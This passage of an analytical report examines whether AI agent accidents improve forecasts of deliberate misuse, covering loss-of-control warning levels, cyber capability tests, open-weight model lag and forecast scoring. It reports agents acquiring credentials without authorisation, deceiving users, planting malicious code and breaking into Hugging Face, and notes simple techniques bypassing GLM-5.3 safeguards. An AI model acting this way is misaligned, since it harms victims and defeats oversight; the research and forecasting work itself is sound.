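Accidents can also suggest what to assess. The framework reduces uncertainty only about uses that somebody has thought of, and Goldstein and Sastry list past incidents as one source of ideas. The message boards at OpenAI, for example, gave testers a good reason to examine agents in groups.

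Assessors judge whether misuse is easy at the performance stage, where they measure reliability, cost, ease of use and improvement over other methods. A single accident provides almost none of this information, because it doesn't show how often similar attempts fail or how the agent compares with other methods. Goldstein and Sastry give an example of a missing comparison. In a 2023 exercise, students at MIT got a chatbot to suggest four pathogens that might cause a pandemic, and policymakers took notice. But the exercise did not test whether the students could have found as much with a search engine, and later studies that made this comparison had less clear results.

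In a better-designed experiment, researchers sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model. The legislators answered the model's letters only slightly less often. Because the experiment compared the model with human writers, it shows how useful the model might be to someone faking public opinion. A similar test for deletions would compare an agent with a one-line script, and the agent might well do worse.

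Only malicious use counts as observed use, so an accident is not evidence at this stage. Goldstein and Sastry recommend recording what the misuse was, who did it and how often, because analysts who reason from capability alone can be wrong about all three. In the 1980s, American officials worried that if encryption code became public, the Soviet Union would use it to break into US networks. Instead, the threat came from criminals who used encryption to hide. Records of observed use are incomplete, since successful attackers try not to be noticed.

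The framework is mostly about people using AI systems, and Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that they say less about agents acting by themselves. It also doesn't obviously cover hijacked agents, although an accident is good evidence of the access a hijacker would gain.

### Warning levels

*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a more direct way of turning incidents into warnings. It adapts indications and warning, a method American intelligence analysts developed after the Second World War to anticipate events such as missile launches. Analysts first list indicators, which are things that would be worrying if they happened. They then look for indications, which are documented evidence that one of those things has happened.

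The list has seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. An agent taking credentials from a company it had no business with would be an indication of unauthorised acquisition of resources. The number and spread of indications determine a warning level.

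| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
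| 5 | Controls no longer work, and harm is happening at scale |

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology assigned Level 2 to that summer's incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI because the agents' actions had reached real systems, even though the agents were being tested, and because all three sets of incidents pointed to the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. In all three, some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and there was a route to the internet.

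The rating looks low by the method's own criteria. The institute found unauthorised acquisition, deception and manipulation in AISI's case of the agent that tried to plant malicious code. Two indicators in the same system can be enough for Level 3, and three in a single case is one of the criteria for Level 4. The Level 4 criteria also mention widespread incidents, which had not occurred, and it is unclear from the published table how many criteria must apply. Two careful analysts could therefore rate the same evidence differently, which would make a change in the level hard to interpret.

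A bigger problem for predicting misuse is that the method is meant to detect AI systems escaping control. Analysts watching for a military attack looked for the enemy's preparations, such as moving troops and equipment. An agent deceiving its own user isn't a step in any criminal's preparations. A version designed to predict misuse would instead track attack kits on sale, falling prices for successful intrusions, or an open-weight model passing a difficult hacking test. The near doubling of free AI attack tools that the Swiss cybersecurity agency reported this autumn would count as an indication.

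The warning levels also come without a date or a probability, as does OpenAI's prediction, published after the Hugging Face break-in, that others might deliberately use such abilities as they spread. Both are sensible attempts to look ahead from agent incidents, but nobody could score either one for accuracy.

### What capability tests measure

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what agents can do. It is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

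METR's tasks are largely software work, not attacks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker where success depends on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Breaking into a server is closer to the tasks that models do well, because an agent can easily check whether it has got in, while choosing a victim who will pay depends more on judgment.

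AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures hacking ability directly. Models made five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which have four levels of difficulty. The easiest suit a person with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest require more than ten years' experience. Such results can be compared fairly directly with the skill threshold for "easy".

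AISI also runs longer attacks on simulated networks. One involves 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert 20 hours. A full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These are prices per attempt, whether or not the attack succeeds. GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11, and DeepSeek did worse.

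These simulated attacks start with the agent already inside the network, and no defenders try to stop it. They therefore omit the break-in, the step that would matter most to an extortionist and one that the agents at Hugging Face completed.

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) introduces a Cyber Weapon Index that tries to cover the whole attack, from the first scan to control of the network. Booz Allen found that a leading model could carry out every stage against a real network without help. It also argues that testing a model by itself understates the danger, because an attacker uses a complete system with tools and a program to run them. That argument is sound, although Booz Allen has a cybersecurity business and describes the results in dramatic terms. The index's simplicity is also an advantage. Sanabria (2026) notes in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* that criminals want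 easy money, so real attacks are much simpler than most hacking challenges.

Threat reports measure what attackers do, which no test can. For example, Google's count of zero-days (software flaws that attackers use before the software's makers know about them) rose sharply in August 2026. The Google Threat Intelligence Group announced in the title of its November report that attacks by agents had crossed "a significant threshold". The zero-day count can't confirm that, because it includes flaws that people found without AI.

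A count of zero-days used in attacks can miss a great deal of misuse, because, as Sanabria argues, opportunistic attackers don't need zero-days while flaws that are years old still work. Sanabria wrote in mid-September that no increase in zero-day use was visible yet, but Google's August figure, which became public in November, suggests that an increase had already begun. This three-month delay makes the count more useful for checking a forecast than for making one.

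### How far behind open-weight models are

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban the people responsible. Once a comparable open-weight model is available, an attacker can use it to avoid both the monitoring and the bans. For many kinds of misuse, the important date is therefore when open-weight models catch up with closed ones.

How long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones depends on what researchers compare. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put the best open-weight model 93 days behind in general ability on 3 December. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January. The gap is apparently wider in hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Lee and Barry (2026) found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best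 closed models had six to seven months earlier.

Based on tests of an earlier model, GLM-5.2, AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by four to seven months. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released four months before it. On the long simulated attacks, it matched one released almost seven months before it. The lag was six to ten months for most of 2025, so it may be shrinking. But AISI cautions that this doesn't show whether open-weight models will soon match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026.

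One of those models was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic thinks comparable models have now arrived. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in September that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. Z.ai had released it in August, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the lag is six or seven months, as Lee and Barry's figure suggests, GLM-5.3 should match models from January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Both findings could be right if GLM-5.3 can do the same kinds of things as Mythos Preview but less reliably. Anthropic also competes with Z.ai and has an interest in describing the open model as dangerous.

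Safeguards are unlikely to close the gap. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking tasks it was set. GLM-5.2 was limited mainly by its hacking ability. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but well below the strongest closed American models.

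A lag of a few months is a large difference when ability grows this fast. If METR's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 3.2 in six months and 3.9 in seven. A model six or seven months behind one with a 27-hour horizon would therefore have a horizon of seven to nine hours. This estimate is rough because it applies a lag in hacking to a measure of software work.

### What an accident has to add

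Accidents are useful for prediction only if they improve on these tests. In symbols, the condition is:

P(M | A, C) ≠ P(M | C)

M is a particular kind of misuse happening within a set period, such as the next 12 months. A is the record of accidents, C is the results of capability tests, and the vertical bar means "given". The left side is the chance of misuse according to someone who knows about both the accidents and the tests, and the right side is the chance according to someone who knows only the tests. If the two are always equal, the accident record doesn't improve the prediction.

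An invented example shows why it isn't enough that misuse tends to follow accidents. Suppose researchers collect 200 cases, each covering one kind of harm over one year.

| Score on capability tests | Accident in the previous year? | Cases | Cases followed by misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Low | No | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| High | Yes | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| High | No | 20 | 10 (50%) |

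Among cases with the same test score, misuse was equally common with and without an earlier accident. Misuse followed 42 of the 100 cases with an accident and 18 of the 100 without one because capable models caused both the accidents and the misuse. The accident record would have been very useful for predicting misuse if, among high-scoring cases, misuse had followed 48 of the 80 with an accident (60%) and two of the 20 without one (10%).

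The Institute for Security and Technology asks whether the summer's incidents happened close together because models at two companies had crossed the same threshold of ability. If so, good capability tests should detect that threshold too, and the break-ins would confirm what the tests had already shown.

Accidents are more likely to improve a forecast of misuse when the tests miss a factor that affects it. A test of hacking skill doesn't measure how many agents have a password to a live database, so a rise in accidental deletions could improve a forecast of hijackings. Accidents are less likely to improve forecasts of attacks in which attackers run their own agents, because the tests more directly measure the skill those attacks require.

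An accident can also make misuse less likely by prompting repairs. The accident record would still be informative and pass the formal test, but anyone who treated each accident as a sign of greater danger would make worse forecasts.

### An illustrative forecast

Lambert's experience shows why a forecast has to name a specific event. In the autumn he wrote that people who warned about open-weight models had in effect made a falsifiable prediction of unprecedented harm. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little sign of that harm and thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos Preview had been open. A wave of serious software flaws followed, which some people called Black October. At the end of that month Lambert largely stood by his argument, but he was nervous about it and admitted he should have been more specific about what "fine" meant. Because the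 two sides had not agreed on what would count as a disaster, October's events could not settle their dispute.

The following forecast only illustrates the method. It starts from July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in, and adds the time open-weight models take to catch up. The result depends on whose estimate of that lag is used.

| Source of the lag | What it compares | Lag | Date when counted from 11 July 2026 |
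|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability | 93 days | 12 October 2026 |
| Edwards and Emberson | General ability | 4 months | November 2026 |
| AISI | Hacking | 4 to 7 months | November 2026 to February 2027 |
| Lee and Barry | Hacking | 6 to 7 months | January to February 2027 |

Lee and Barry's estimate is the most suitable because it concerns hacking and is based on a newer model than AISI's. It gives the date when attackers might get the ability, and they would then need time to use it. A reasonable forecast would cover the first half of 2027:

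*Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, an attacker will break into an organisation using at least ten agents that run on an open-weight model and share their discoveries with one another.*

The forecast counts as correct if a national cybersecurity agency, the victim, or a security company that investigated the attack confirms all of this in a public report by 31 December 2027. The extra six months allow for slow reporting. The forecast counts as wrong if nobody can tell which model the attacker used, which makes it a little harder to fulfil than it should be. It also counts as wrong if the first such attack happened in December 2026, because the date is part of the forecast.

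An attack could happen without being easy, so a second forecast should cover ease. One possible forecast is that by 30 June 2027 a public test will show agents on an open-weight model completing AISI's 32-step attack in at least one run in 20, for under $1,000 per success. Checking this forecast wouldn't require waiting for a criminal attack, but the other thresholds for "easy" would remain unmeasured, including how well the agents do against real defenders.

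These dates may be too early, because researchers measure the lag between released models, and most of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased one. If that model was, for example, three months ahead of anything the public could use, the window should start in April or May. Attackers would also need enough computing power to run hundreds of agents, which could delay it further.

A more basic objection is that the accident does very little to help predict the date, which is what the forecasting idea is meant to do. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, on 9 July, two days before the agents broke in. A forecaster who knew nothing about the Hugging Face accident could have started from that release and predicted the same months. The accident was still useful because it showed forecasters what event to watch for. Few people would otherwise have thought to predict that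 agents would pool their discoveries.

### How to score it

The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster uses only capability tests and gives the pooled attack a 10% chance, while another also considers the accident and gives it 20%.

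| | Tests only (10%) | Tests and accident (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| The attack happens | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| It doesn't happen | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

One result can't show which forecaster was better informed. If the true probability is 20%, the attack won't happen four times out of five, and in those cases the forecaster who ignored the accident will score better. Over many similar forecasts, the forecaster who took accidents into account would score better by an average of only 0.01 per forecast. It would take about 250 independent forecasts to clearly distinguish that advantage from luck, or fewer if accidents changed the probabilities more.

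Human judgment is not a quick substitute for a long record. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking groups of experts to make and revise forecasts about future models, but concede that such forecasts have a mixed history. They cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts from 16 papers. In most of the papers, fewer than half of the forecasts proved correct.

### Testing the idea on past cases

A backtest applies a forecasting rule to events that have already happened. The simplest rule is that a deliberate version follows each new kind of agent accident within a fixed period. The accident counts as a warning if the deliberate version arrives in that period and as a false alarm if it doesn't. If the deliberate version came first, the case is a reversal.

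Four kinds of accident have dates that are good enough to try this, although each result depends on which attack counts as the match.

| Accident | Latest plausible match | Earliest plausible match |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted database (Replit, July 2025) | JADEPUFFER, 11 months later | Amazon Q, 6 days earlier |
| Invented package names (data public by January 2025) | Malware under an invented name, 15 to 22 months later | Malware that registries had already removed |
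| Break-in (Hugging Face, July 2026) | Suspected Chinese campaign in mid-August 2026, about a month later | Extortion with Claude Code, at least 10 months earlier |
| Agents pooling discoveries (Hugging Face, July 2026) | None known | None known |

The account of the Chinese campaign comes from Booz Allen, which mentions reports that suspected state hackers had used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country. The campaign is a poor match for the break-in because spies and extortionists had already used agents to enter other people's systems the year before. For the Replit deletion and the invented names, the later match is better, as the earlier comparisons showed.

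The next table counts the results under different rules.

| Rule | Warnings | False alarms | Reversals | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest match, within 24 months | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Latest match, within 12 months | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Best match, within 24 months | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Best match, within 12 months | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Earliest match | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The same cases make the idea look perfect or worthless, depending on choices an analyst could make after seeing the dates. The third row is probably the fairest, but even its evidence is extremely weak. With two successes in three decided cases, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 9% to 99%. That calculation also wrongly assumes that the cases are independent and typical.

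The number of false alarms is low mostly because the accidents chosen had well-known attacks to compare them with. For a fair backtest, researchers could start with the 90 incidents without an attacker in Wang and colleagues' catalog, fix a rule for what counts as a match, and only then look for a deliberate version of each. Many of those incidents are less than a year old, so a 24-month test could not be complete before late 2028.

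A fair backtest would also have to start with attacks and check whether any accident came before them. The North Korean attackers who designed packages to appeal to language models, for example, didn't need an accident to inspire them. If most attacks had no earlier accident, tracking accidents would give little protection, even if every recorded accident was a true warning.

The formal test requires more than a complete count of warnings, false alarms and missed attacks. Analysts would also need to know what capability tests showed at the time of each accident, and what someone with only those results would have forecast. Testers could make this possible for future cases by publishing a dated probability of each kind of misuse alongside their results. Someone who had also seen accident reports could publish a second probability on the same day. Once the outcomes were known, comparing the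 accuracy of the two forecasts would show what the accident reports had added.
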